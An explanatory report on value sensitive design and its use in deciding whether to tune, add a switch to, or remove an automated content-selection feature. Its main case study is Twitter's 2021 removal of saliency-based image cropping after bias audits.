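# Value sensitive design and the choice between tuning and removing an automated default in AI content selection

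## What value sensitive design is, and the decision it is asked to guide

Many online services select content automatically. A photo app crops each picture to fit a preview, and a social network ranks some posts above others. When such a feature draws complaints, its owner has to decide whether to improve it, let people switch it off, keep it off unless people turn it on, or remove it. Value sensitive design, a method for bringing human values into the design of technology, is an obvious candidate to guide that decision, although its founders developed it for a somewhat different purpose.

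### The four options

A content-selection feature, such as the ranking of posts in a social media feed, is a part of a product that uses an algorithm to determine which content, or which part of it, a person sees first or at all. The automated default is what the algorithm does when the user has chosen nothing. For example, someone who uploads a tall photo without changing any settings gets a preview cropped around a spot the software picked. If the owner ends the automated selection, something still has to appear on the screen for people who choose nothing. This is the replacement default, such as a feed in chronological order.

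| Option | What the owner does | What someone who chooses nothing gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Changes the model, its objective, its weights or its data | An altered automated selection |
| Opt-out | Adds a switch and leaves the automation on | The same automated selection as before |
| Opt-in | Adds a switch and turns the automation off | The replacement default |
| Removal | Ends the automated selection | The replacement default |

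For a person who never opens the settings, an opt-out changes nothing and an opt-in has the same effect as removal. An owner can also combine the options, for instance by tuning a feed and adding a switch. An owner who removes a default may replace it with a user-controlled alternative, in which the user makes the selection or sets the rule for it. One example is a cropping tool that the person posting works by hand. The option Twitter eventually chose for its automatic image cropping is near the bottom of the table.

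### Where the method came from

The founders of value sensitive design worked on, among other problems, bias in what a screen shows first. In the early 1990s Batya Friedman, who later became a professor at the University of Washington's Information School, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum began to study bias in computer systems, including the order in which airline reservation systems listed flights. Friedman gave a simpler example in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *What Are We Building, and Why?*. A programmer has an alphabetical database of people who need organs and a screen with room for only some of the names. The easiest option is to show the top of the list. But people tend to stop looking once they find a match, so a patient whose name begins with A does better than one whose name begins with Z. This bias involves no learning algorithm and no intent to harm, so an owner who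 replaces an algorithm with a simple rule may still have a biased system.

Friedman and Nissenbaum called this technical bias in an analysis published in 1996. They distinguished it from bias that already exists in society and that designers carry into a system, and from emergent bias, which appears when people use a system in a setting its designers did not anticipate.

Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn examined human agency and responsible system design. The name first appeared in a 1996 magazine article. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up a laboratory for the approach. Philosophers and social scientists were already studying computing, but they gave engineers little guidance, and the two research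 communities that worked on design concentrated on the workplace. Friedman and her collaborators wanted a method for any technology in any setting. They rejected names such as "value-centered design" because they expected values to be considered alongside ordinary engineering concerns rather than dominate them.

The approach has since spread considerably. Friedman told Hendrix that Microsoft acknowledges drawing heavily on it for the company's AI impact assessments. The second edition of the book, which the Value Sensitive Design Lab announced in 2026, covers 22 methods.

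### What counts as a value

In their 2006 chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as what a person or group considers important in life. Their examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. The current working definition keeps this breadth but adds a focus on ethics and morality.

The chapter also lists thirteen values that designers often encounter, two of which bear directly on automated selection. One is freedom from bias, where bias means systematic unfairness to individuals or groups. The other is autonomy, people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them reach their goals. Friedman and colleagues distinguish such values from usability, because a system can be easy to learn and quick to use and still be objectionable. Evidence that people find an automatic feature convenient therefore does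 not settle whether a company should keep it.

The definition also does not specify which value should take priority when values conflict. Friedman and Hendry decline to prescribe an ethical theory and leave each project to choose its own. They acknowledge that some moral philosophers find this approach underspecified.

### Stakeholders, and whose values are whose

Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by its use without using it themselves. In the standard example, designers of medical records systems have often considered hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses but given too little weight to the privacy of patients, who are indirect stakeholders. When a system crops a photo, the person who posts it and the people who scroll past it are direct stakeholders, and a friend who is cropped out is an indirect one. Friedman and Hendry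 treat these as roles that one person can move between. A police officer on duty is a direct stakeholder in her patrol car's camera, but she becomes an indirect one if a colleague's car records her on an evening walk.

An early project shows that designers who study only users can miss the concerns of other people a technology affects. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues tested, partly by measuring heart rates, whether office workers benefit from a large screen showing a live view of the plaza outside. The camera also filmed people crossing the plaza, who did not know they were being shown indoors. The researchers surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, and the difference held whether one person or millions would see the images.

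On a large platform, almost everyone is an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, Friedman and colleagues prioritize people whom a system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat.

Designers also have to distinguish three sets of values. Designer values are those that the people building the system bring with them, including their professional standards. Explicitly supported values are those the designers commit the system to in advance. Stakeholder values matter to some of the people affected, but perhaps not to others. UrbanSim, a program that Borning and others built to forecast how a city will grow under different policies, involved all three. The team committed the program to fairness, accountability and democracy. The team's members leaned towards environmental sustainability, while stakeholders held values such as walkable neighbourhoods, property rights and space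 for business expansion. Because of the commitment to democracy, the team decided that the model should not favour any of these stakeholder values, and let people pick the indicators that mattered to them.

The distinction is useful in a dispute over a default. If a company has committed itself to freedom from bias, a feature that treats some faces worse than others violates that commitment, however many users like it. If the complaint rests on a value that other stakeholders do not share, such as a preference for chronological feeds, letting users switch the default off may be enough.

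A value tension arises when serving one value, or one group's values, sets back another. For example, software that lets parents track a teenager's phone serves safety but limits the teenager's independence. Friedman and Hendry prefer "tension" to "trade-off" because designers who think in trade-offs expect to sacrifice one value and may stop looking for a design that serves both. They also hold that settling a tension is ultimately the designer's responsibility. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes techniques that can help, such as rejecting any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes. However, *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) points out that value sensitive design has no concrete procedure for turning values into design requirements, so the decision-maker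 keeps considerable discretion.

### The three investigations

In a conceptual investigation, designers identify a technology's direct and indirect stakeholders and the values involved. They work out what a value such as trust or privacy means in the case at hand and consider which values should carry more weight.

In an empirical investigation, researchers study how the people affected understand those values and rank them when they conflict. They can use any method from the social sciences, including interviews, surveys and experiments, and they look for gaps between what people say and what they do.

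A technical investigation focuses on the technology itself and how its properties help or hinder the values at stake. It can examine an existing system or a new design. For example, office video systems that blur the picture give workers more privacy than those that show a sharp one, but colleagues can see less about who is around.

Designers may start with any of the three and are supposed to repeat them, so that the results of each can change the others. The first project to do this thoroughly concerned cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a returning browser. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began by defining informed consent through five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then examined how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had gained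 options for declining cookies, but by default they still accepted every cookie and disclosed nothing about it.

The team next redesigned the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as a site set it, and a click opened a tool for managing it. Their evaluations led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent grow numb to them or start to accept and decline without thinking. This empirical finding changed the concept with which the project began. An owner who hopes to answer complaints by adding a choice risks the same problem.

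### Technology, use and the option of doing without

The founders of value sensitive design call their view of technology interactional, meaning that a technology's features make some values easier to serve and others harder, but do not fix how people will use it. A screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also be used for prying or weeding, but it works badly as a ladle. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability within an organisation but makes privacy difficult. Friedman and Hendry add that the arrangements around a technology, including opt-in and opt-out rules, can influence its effects. Two companies could therefore run the same ranking model and get different results because one left it on for everybody.

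The founders also allow for removing a feature or never building it. Friedman and colleagues quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who complained in 1972 that technologists ask how to make things safe when a simple man might ask "Do we need these things?" Friedman and Hendry write that a design team may decide not to build, or may go back to an earlier solution. They imagine a team that finds fault with a brand of electronic voting machine and recommends returning to the old mechanical, paper-based system. The example is brief and hypothetical, though, and leaves out how the team would weigh the disruption to officials and voters who had grown used to the machines.

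### A method for early design, and disputes that come late

Friedman and colleagues describe value sensitive design as an effort to influence technology "early in and throughout the design process". Northeastern University's teaching material *Three Modes of Investigation* similarly presents empirical work as a study of the social context into which designers plan to introduce a technology. Most disputes about automated defaults start later, when the feature is already running and the complaint is about what people have seen it do.

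Friedman and colleagues, the founders of value sensitive design, warn that unexpected values and conflicts often emerge after deployment, so they advise designers to build software flexible enough to change in response. This helps an owner who followed the advice from the start, but *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) reports that AI developers frequently treat ethics as a late intervention, after the architecture is fixed or harm has appeared. AI systems also keep changing as people use them, and the designers in that study struggled to anticipate how the values involved would shift. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) adds that unclear roles and organisational structures inside companies make it harder to put values into practice.

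Friedman told Hendrix that work on values has to continue once a system is in use. She compared it to inspecting a bridge every year for new cracks, and said that engineers have less experience doing this with digital materials. The comparison fits tuning well, since an inspector assumes the bridge should be there and looks for faults. It is less helpful to an owner who has to decide whether a feature should exist when the people whose values count have already formed habits around it.

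## How Twitter came to remove automatic image cropping

In 2021 Twitter (now X) stopped automatically cropping ordinary photos after users found cases in which the software favored white faces over Black ones. The company could have repaired the model instead, but its own researchers argued against relying on a repair, because even a model that treated every group equally would take the decision about how to crop away from the people posting the photos. Twitter published its analysis and code so that outsiders could check both the tests and the reasoning.

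### How the software chose a crop

People have been able to post photos directly on Twitter since 2011. The company cropped them in the timeline so that previews had a consistent size and more posts fitted on a screen. At first the software centred each preview on the most prominent face it could find, or on the middle of the picture if it found none. Twitter's *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*, which announced a replacement in January 2018, explained that this worked poorly because many photos contain no faces, and the detector missed some faces and reported others that were not there.

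The new model predicted saliency, meaning how likely people are to look at each part of an image when they view it freely. Researchers measure saliency by recording people's gaze with eye trackers. Viewers tend to look at faces, text, animals and high-contrast areas, and a neural network trained on these recordings can predict where they would look in a new picture. The best networks were too slow for a service that received millions of images a day, so Twitter's engineers trained a smaller network to imitate larger ones and removed parts that used a lot of computation but contributed little. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (2018), the technical paper behind the model, reports a tenfold speed-up with no loss of accuracy on a standard set of test images.

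Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe how the software turned these predictions into a preview:

1. The model divides the image into a grid of points and gives each point a saliency score.
2. The software takes the point with the highest score as the focal point.
3. If the scores on the left and right sides of the image are almost mirror images of each other, the software ignores the focal point and crops around the centre.
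4. Otherwise it trims either the width or the height, never both, and keeps the focal point as close to the middle of the crop as the edges of the picture allow.

The software cropped each image once for every preview shape that different devices needed. If a phone photo is 900 pixels wide and 1,600 tall, a preview in the wide 16:9 format keeps the full width but only 506 pixels of the height, less than a third. If the focal point is 700 pixels from the top, viewers see only the strip from 447 to 953 pixels until they open the picture. When two people are far apart vertically in such an image, the preview can show only one of them, and the position of the focal point determines which one.

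### The complaints of September 2020

Colin Madland, a university manager in Vancouver, was trying to work out why the video-calling program Zoom kept erasing a Black colleague's head. He posted pictures of the problem on Twitter, and the mobile preview consistently showed his own face and not his colleague's, even after he swapped their positions, according to BBC News' *Twitter investigates racial bias in image previews*. Other users began to run tests. In the best-known one, Tony Arcieri, an American programmer, made tall collages of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell. *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) reports that the preview showed McConnell wherever Arcieri placed the two faces and whatever colour he made their ties. Obama appeared only when Arcieri inverted the picture's colours.

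Other pairs gave the opposite result. Höppner's employer, the German broadcaster DW, tried the footballers Jerome Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger, then the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise, and both times the preview hid the white man. The researcher Vinay Prabhu ran 92 informal trials with standardised portraits on a white background and found a preference for Black faces. Twitter's chief design officer, Dantley Davis, edited out Madland's glasses and facial hair, which seemed to correct the problem. He attributed the original result to the contrast between those features and Madland's skin. Single examples were enough to show that the model could favour white people over Black people, but not to determine whether it did so systematically.

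Twitter had tested for bias before launching the model and found none. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that staff put two faces in one image and noted which face contained the highest-scoring point. They ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons: white faces with Black, Indian and Asian faces, and men with women. But 200 trials leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a model that scored the white face higher 54% of the time could easily have passed.

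In the same post, dated 1 October 2020, Twitter promised to rely less on automated cropping and to give people more control over how their photos would look. Its new analysis was still under way at the time.

### Testing for race and gender

Yee and Tantipongpipat were on Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which the company largely disbanded after its sale in 2022. Mishra was on a research team that worked on models of tweet content. The three built a dataset of celebrity photos from Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia, and took each person's gender and ethnic group from its labels. Their comparisons covered 621 images of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men.

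For each of the six pairings of these groups, the researchers drew one random photo from each group, placed the two side by side and recorded which contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing, which reduced the margin of error to one percentage point.

Their standard of fairness was demographic parity, which here means that when two groups compete for a crop, the model chooses each equally often. A group suffers disparate impact if its rate of being chosen, divided by the other group's rate, is no higher than 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for harmless differences. With perfect parity, each group is chosen half the time, so the ratio is 1.

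Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports how far the model departed from choosing each group 50% of the time. The model favoured women over men by 8 points, meaning it chose the woman in about 58% of comparisons. Some users had complained that the software preferred men, but it did not on this dataset. The model also favoured white people over Black people by 4 points overall, with a gap of 7 points among women and 2 among men.

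An outside audit by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, found much larger gaps. They used portraits of volunteers with neutral expressions, taken under controlled conditions. For each pairing, they made 500 images in the same long, thin format as the Obama and McConnell collage, with two equally large faces stacked and white space between them. The percentages below for this audit come from their published counts.

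| How often Twitter's model chose | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 58% | 66% |
| White people over Black people | 54% | 70% |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women over Black men | 64% | 90% |

The audit also covered the cropping tools that Google and Apple offer to developers. Apple's tool chose the Black face more often in all four pairings of a Black person with a white one. Prabhu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from any of these rates, because changing an image's shape, lighting or background could alter them radically. Prabhu's own 92 trials had used the same collection of portraits and had given the opposite result. Both studies found that the model favoured women and white people, but neither can show how large the gap was among the photos people actually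 posted.

The company's researchers also found that the racial gap depended partly on what else was in the picture. When they scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women weakened, but the gender gap remained. One possible explanation is contrast, since most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. Yee and colleagues treat this as speculation and add that it would not excuse the result. They did not examine whether the eye-tracking data was biased.

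### Crops on women's bodies

Users had also complained that previews sometimes showed a woman's chest or legs instead of her face. Many suspected that the model had learned a "male gaze", the term in film theory for presenting women as objects for men to look at. The company's researchers checked 100 photos of women and 100 of men. Each photo was at least 1.25 times as tall as it was wide and had more than one salient region. At most three crops in each group missed the head, and those landed on things such as the number on a sports shirt. A smaller check on photos that showed more skin gave similar results.

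The outside auditors looked at 336 photos of women on the red carpet, from seven albums that Disney's television division had published. In 138 of them, or 41%, Twitter's software produced the kind of crop users had complained about. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums. Google's tool cut into the face in only three photos, and Apple's model kept the face in all of them.

Most of the difference between 3% and 41% probably comes from how the two teams chose their photos. Twitter's researchers took tall pictures with several salient regions from a general collection of celebrity photos, which made full-length figures more likely but did not guarantee them. The auditors had noticed that the offending previews on Twitter tended to come from red-carpet events, so they chose full-length pictures of women in front of a wall of company logos. Their 41% is therefore the failure rate under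 conditions already known to cause trouble, while Twitter's 3% is closer to a rate for celebrity photos in general. The audit included no men, so it could not show whether the software treated women worse than men in the same setting.

The two teams largely agree about the cause. The model gave high saliency scores to text, logos and accessories, which in a full-length photo are often level with the body. In some of the red-carpet pictures, the crop kept the face only because a logo was next to it. This is evidence against the theory that the model had learned to favor women's bodies. But the explanation is little comfort to a woman whose photo appears without her head, since people scrolling past don't know why it was cropped that way. Event photographers also routinely take red-carpet photos, so an average over all celebrity photos is a poor measure of how well the feature serves them.

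### The effect of always taking the highest score

One cause of unequal treatment was the cropping rule, separate from the model's predictions. Suppose a photo contains two faces, and the model gives one a score of 0.51 and the other 0.49. A rule that always takes the higher score shows the first face and leaves out the second in every preview, even though the scores are nearly equal. A rule that picked a face at random in proportion to the scores would show the first face about 51% of the time.

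Yee and colleagues call this effect argmax bias, after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest value. They illustrate it with a collage of AI researchers in which the top and bottom halves have almost the same scores. The software always cropped to the bottom half, although the second-highest point was in the top half. The same would happen with an exact tie if the software broke ties the same way each time. The effect grows as pictures spread, because a small number of images account for a large share of what people see. The researchers also theorize that viewers may come to associate an event with whoever is in the preview, but user studies would have to confirm this.

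The rule can also turn slight differences in scores into a large gap between groups. If women outscore men in 58 of every 100 pairs and men outscore women in the other 42, always by 0.51 to 0.49, taking the highest score shows the woman 58% of the time. Choosing at random in proportion to the scores shows her 51% of the time in the 58 pairs and 49% of the time in the other 42, or 50.2% overall. Real scores vary more than this, but the example suggests that Twitter might have removed much of the measured disparity without retraining the model.

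Twitter's researchers recommended removing the crop even though they had listed a plausible repair among the alternatives. Removal therefore needed more justification than it would have if tuning could not have worked.

### Why equal treatment would not have been enough

The researchers base their case on representational harm, which is harm done by how a person or group is portrayed rather than by a loss of money, work or services. Demographic parity measures how often each group appears in the crop, but being chosen is not always a benefit. The researchers ask readers to imagine a photo of a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, first as software engineers and then as criminals. The engineer who is cropped out loses recognition, while the criminal who is shown bears the stigma. A model that chose each person half the time would satisfy demographic parity but could still do harm in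 both cases, because it cannot account for what the picture is about.

Yee and colleagues then question the premise of the feature. Saliency cropping assumes that every image has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, and that data on where people look can identify it. But a person posting a photo may want to draw attention to something else. When the software chooses the crop, the preview can change the meaning of the post, and under the old system users could not choose the crop themselves. Adjusting the group rates does not give them that choice.

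Later tests added a practical reason to doubt that parity between a few groups would have been enough, though they came after Twitter had changed the feature and so cannot have influenced its decision. After Twitter released its code, *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, 2021) reported evidence that the model also passed over people with grey or white hair, people in headscarves and wheelchair users. In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő applied Twitter's method to household photos from around the world, comparing the poorest quarter of homes with the richest for 31 kinds of object and space. Crops tended to favour the poorer homes' floors, walls and ceilings but the richer homes' soap, spices and books, apparently because the model picked out clutter, shiny surfaces and logos. Tuning the model for race and gender could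 have left all of these patterns in place or made some of them worse.

The paper acknowledges some of the limits of its argument. It accepts that automatic cropping may suit services with smaller audiences, less sensitive content or more uniform photos. It also cites the scholar Jennifer Nash, who holds that control over one's own image has significant limits as a remedy, because viewers bring their own ideas about race to whatever they see.

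Two further difficulties seem more serious. First, the complaint that users had no choice does not by itself require removal, because a preview that people could correct would have given them a choice and kept the automation for everyone content with it. To justify removal, one must also show that the default would do too much harm to people who never correct it. Second, manual cropping gives control to the person who posts a photo, who is often not the person in it. A user who crops by hand can cut out a friend just as the software did. Showing the whole picture protects both the poster and the person pictured, which a manual cropping tool would not.

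### Six ways to show a picture

Yee and colleagues compare the old system with five alternatives. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and not measurements.

| Approach | Control for the person posting | Risk when several faces compete | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop around the highest score (the old system) | None | High | Tiny differences in score can produce systematic disparities |
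| Choose the focal point at random, in proportion to the scores | None | Reduced | The same photo can get different crops, and some will centre on something dull |
| Crop around an average of the high-scoring points | None | Reduced | Small edits move the crop, which may also fall in the empty space between two people |
| Offer several high-scoring points and let the user pick | Some | Greatly reduced | More work for the user, and perhaps no good option on the list |
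| Let the user choose any focal point | Full | None | An extra task for everyone, including people who do not care about the crop |
| Do not crop, and add a border where needed | The picture appears as uploaded | None | Borders waste space, and very long or wide pictures shrink until they are hard to read |

Random choice and averaging are forms of tuning that address the disparity between groups but give the user no control over the crop. The two options that ask the user to pick a focal point provide that control but add a small task to every post. One focal point can work for every preview shape, so this takes less effort than cropping the photo separately for each device. The researchers also suggest combinations, such as cropping automatically but asking the user to confirm when the highest-scoring points are spread across the picture.

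Showing the whole picture is the only option in the table that removes the selection without giving the user anything to do. Its main drawback is that people scrolling see fewer posts at once. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people identify an image's content faster from an automatic crop than from an uncropped version, and that they prefer cropped thumbnails to shrunken ones. So the old feature helped viewers, which its critics do not deny. They describe the choice as an old tension in software design between giving people control and saving their time and attention.

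### What Twitter removed and what it kept

In March 2021 Twitter began testing uncropped previews with a small group of users of its iPhone and Android apps. It launched them for everyone on those apps on 5 May. The first version of the researchers' paper appeared on 18 May, and Twitter published a summary of the findings the next day.

The change applied only to posts with a single image, as Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today* (2021) noted, although many users called it "the end of cropping". Twitter had previously cropped every picture that was not already in the 16:9 format. Now photos of standard shape appeared in full, and Inquirer Technology's *Twitter removes automatic image cropping on iOS, Android* (2021) gives the ratios as 2:1 and 3:4. Twitter also added an accurate preview to the window where people write a post, so they could see how a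 photo would look before publishing it.

Very long or wide pictures remained a problem, and Twitter had warned in October 2020 that it might have to treat them differently. In its summary of 19 May 2021, two weeks after the launch, Twitter wrote of reducing its dependence on machine learning rather than ending it. The website got the change after the apps did, according to iMore's *Twitter is now showing full-sized images on the web*.

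In the terms of this report's opening table, Twitter chose removal for standard photos and made the uncropped image the default. This was not strictly a user-controlled alternative, because the release gave people no tool for choosing a focal point. Users gained control because the software stopped cropping these photos and because they could see in advance how a photo would appear. Anyone who disliked the preview could crop the photo before posting it.

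Artists and photographers were the most prominent critics of the old crop, according to TechRadar's *Twitter rolls out full-size image preview*, which adds that the crop also had fans. Artists complained that previews misrepresented or disfigured their work, a problem that no test of group parity would have detected. PhilSTAR Life's *Twitter rolls out bigger and better image options on Android and iOS* reported that some users regretted losing a running joke in which a harmless preview hid a surprise in the rest of the picture. These users had learned to express themselves through the crop, which its designers presumably never intended.

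### How far this was value sensitive design

Yee and colleagues cite value sensitive design as an influence on their work, along with feminist research on computing, human-centred design and design justice, a movement for design led by marginalised communities. They credit value sensitive design with the principles that researchers should develop their technical work and moral goals together and should combine numerical with qualitative analysis. The paper follows both principles, as its account of representational harm and user agency amounts to a conceptual investigation, and its tests of the model and comparison of alternatives amount to a technical one.

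The empirical investigation is much more limited. The researchers took their questions from complaints that users had posted, so stakeholders did shape the study. But they did not interview or survey the people affected, or systematically separate the interests of those who post photos, those who appear in them and those who scroll past. They call for user studies to compare the six approaches, with a focus on people from marginalised groups, and say these studies are needed to develop a viable alternative. By the time their paper appeared, Twitter had given one alternative to everyone on its mobile apps. The company says the trial in March drew positive feedback, but does not say how much or from whom.

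The order of events also makes it hard to credit the method with the decision. Twitter promised to reduce automated cropping within weeks of the complaints, when its own analyses had not yet shown any racial or gender bias. At the same time, it committed to the principle that users should get the picture they see in the preview, so the designers had not settled on this value in advance. The analysis may well have strengthened the company's resolve or influenced the design it tested in March, but Twitter had already decided to rely less on automated cropping.

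The missing user studies matter more for the choice of a replacement than for the objection to letting software decide how people present themselves. That objection rests mainly on an argument about agency, which a survey showing that most users liked the crop would not refute. The choice of a replacement depends on whether people would rather pick a focal point than lose screen space, and whether those the old crop had misrepresented would be content with a full-size picture. Twitter relied on a product launch to answer these factual questions.

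## Conceptual investigation: telling a faulty feature from one that should not exist

A better model might have stopped Twitter's automatic crop from favouring some faces over others, but it could not have resolved the complaint that software was controlling how people's photos would look. Owners of a feature need to separate these two kinds of objection before they retrain a model or commission a survey. In value sensitive design, they do this in the conceptual investigation. The method's founders explain in some detail how to find the values at stake, but say much less about how to decide when those values mean a feature should not exist.

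### From stakeholders to value tensions

Friedman and colleagues recommend that designers list the stakeholders, work out what each group stands to gain or lose, link those gains and losses to values, define the values carefully and then look for conflicts. Suppose a news app puts an AI-written summary above every article. The app's readers are direct stakeholders. The journalists who wrote the articles and the people named in them are indirect stakeholders, at least while they are not using the app themselves. The gains, losses and values might look like this:

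| Who | Possible benefit or harm | Value involved |
|---|---|---|
| A reader in a hurry | Learns the main points in seconds and has time for other things | Autonomy |
| A reader who opens nothing else | Believes a mistake or misses an important qualification | Trust |
| The journalist | Loses readers, and loses control over how the article first appears | Ownership and property |
| Someone named in the article | Looks worse because the summary leaves out their side | Human welfare |

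All four values come from the founders' list, which they offer as a prompt, not a complete inventory. One benefit can involve several values. In the founders' study of screens that showed office workers the plaza outside, a better mood could affect creativity, productivity and physical health as well as psychological welfare. Friedman and colleagues also ask designers to find representatives or advocates for people who cannot easily speak for themselves, such as children.

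How a team defines a value can decide whether it tunes or removes a feature. Friedman, Kahn and a colleague defined trust as a relationship between people, in which someone believes that others who could harm her would not. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 publication on computer security, instead called systems trustworthy if they performed as expected. By that definition, a news summary without errors deserves trust, and the owner only needs to tune the feature. If trust also depends on goodwill, readers may have reason to distrust even an error-free summary if the company added it to keep them from leaving the app. A team that adopts either definition without discussion may have chosen between tuning and removal without noticing.

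Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, makes a similar point about privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible. If it means control, the app should let users decide what they share and change their minds later. If it means respecting the norms of each setting, the app may pass medical data to a doctor but not to an employer.

Van de Poel suggests getting from such definitions to a design through a hierarchy, with values at the top, more specific norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. Designers can also build the hierarchy upwards by asking what a requirement is for, which suits an owner whose feature already exists. For Twitter's crop, part of the answer would have been that viewers could scan more posts at once. Stating the purpose this plainly makes it easier to see whether something simpler would serve it.

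Van de Poel separates conflicts between values from conflicts between people. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety equipment, and this conflict remains even if everyone agrees about what matters. People can also disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, how to define it or what it requires in a particular design. In the news app, the reader's time conflicts with the journalist's control. Readers and journalists who both want accuracy may also disagree about whether a summary is accurate when every sentence is true but a key qualification is missing.

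Researchers who apply the method to AI usually do some conceptual work but often leave out the details. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviews 37 studies published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds, but only one reported repeating any of them. Researchers rarely explained how they had identified stakeholders, and few used an explicit method to resolve tensions. Most of the values came from earlier literature or the researchers themselves rather than from the people affected.

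### Would perfect performance answer the objection?

The founders' steps produce a list of values and tensions, but an owner still has to match each objection to a remedy. One way is to ask whether the objection would remain if the feature fully met its performance target. If it would disappear, the critics are describing a fault, and tuning is the natural response. Otherwise, making the feature work better will not satisfy them.

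The usability expert Jakob Nielsen used similar reasoning in an example that Friedman and colleagues cite. He imagined a computer system that asks applicants for unemployment benefits many personal questions and checks their answers for signs of fraud. The system could be very easy to use, but some people would still find it unacceptable because it invades their privacy. Even if it caught every fraud and never accused an honest person, the questions would be just as intrusive.

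The answer depends on the target. Twitter's model aimed to predict where people look, and even a perfect version would have cut people out of pictures. So an owner whose feature fails the test should repeat it with the best target anyone can propose. If a different target would resolve the objection, the owner can still tune the feature. If no reasonable target would resolve it, the objection is to automated selection itself.

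A feed might rank posts by how likely each user is to click on them, and a user might complain that she never sees her sister's posts. If she would have clicked on them, the model predicted wrongly and a better one would fix the problem. But if she clicks more often on arguments between strangers, a perfect model would rank her sister's posts even lower. The problem is then the choice of clicks as the target, and the owner could instead rank posts by what users later say was worth their time. Another user might object to any company deciding which political news people see first, and no change of target would resolve his objection.

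He should also look at what would replace the ranking. A chronological feed also puts some posts first, and it favours people who post often. Its rule is easier to understand and harder for the company to slant, which may be all he wants. But if he objects that some voices drown out others, removing the ranking could leave the problem in place or make it worse. An objection to automated selection supports removing it only if the replacement default is less open to the same objection.

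Autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, shows that a feature can become more objectionable as it gets better at its task. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) reports on an analysis by University of Bristol researchers of recommender systems and similar software. Such systems pursue their own goals and are not designed to be neutral about what users choose. If the goal is to keep people watching, a system that achieves it perfectly works against a viewer who meant to stop and go to bed.

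Autoplay also has two parts, picking a video and starting it, and the viewer's complaint is mostly about the second. An owner could keep the suggestion on the screen but stop videos from starting by themselves, so it makes sense to apply the test to each part of a feature separately.

The autoplay case is harder if the system aims to start a video only when the viewer would, on reflection, want to see it. If it worked perfectly, it would stop at bedtime, and the only remaining complaint would be that nobody had asked the viewer. Some people would consider that a serious loss and others would not care, a disagreement the test can isolate but not settle.

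Some objections to the news summary would disappear if it worked perfectly, and others would not. The complaint that it invents facts would disappear. The journalist's complaint that people no longer open the article would remain, and might grow, since a better summary gives them less reason to read on. It is unclear whether a third complaint, that the summary leaves out what matters, would disappear, because readers want different things from the same article. A tenant and a landlord reading about a new rent law would not pick the same three points. The company could train the model on average ratings, but a perfect score would then mean only that the summary suited the average reader. A user-controlled alternative, in which readers say what they want to know, does not need one standard for everyone.

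The test can mislead an owner in two other ways. First, a complaint that a perfect feature would resolve may still justify removal, because perfection may be out of reach. If an app summarises medical news and one error in ten thousand could lead someone to stop taking a drug, the owner should compare the best summary anyone can build with no summary at all. Second, an objection that would remain even if the feature worked perfectly may not be very strong. Some people dislike all automation, but that is not enough reason to take a useful feature away from everyone else.

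### Autonomy does not require control over everything

Many objections that survive the test concern autonomy, in that the software made a choice the user should have made. Autonomy was also the most common value in Cociancig and Heuer's review, appearing in 17 of the 37 studies. But not every loss of control can justify removing a feature, because almost all automated features take some control from the user.

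The circle around the founders of value sensitive design addressed this problem early. In the 1990s, researchers were starting to build software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sorting mail. They judged these agents by criteria such as competence, correctness, efficiency and reliability. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed user autonomy as an essential additional criterion. An agent that did its job well could therefore still be a bad agent if it undermined the user's autonomy. Friedman and Nissenbaum also discussed when designers may justifiably limit autonomy, so they did not treat it as an absolute right.

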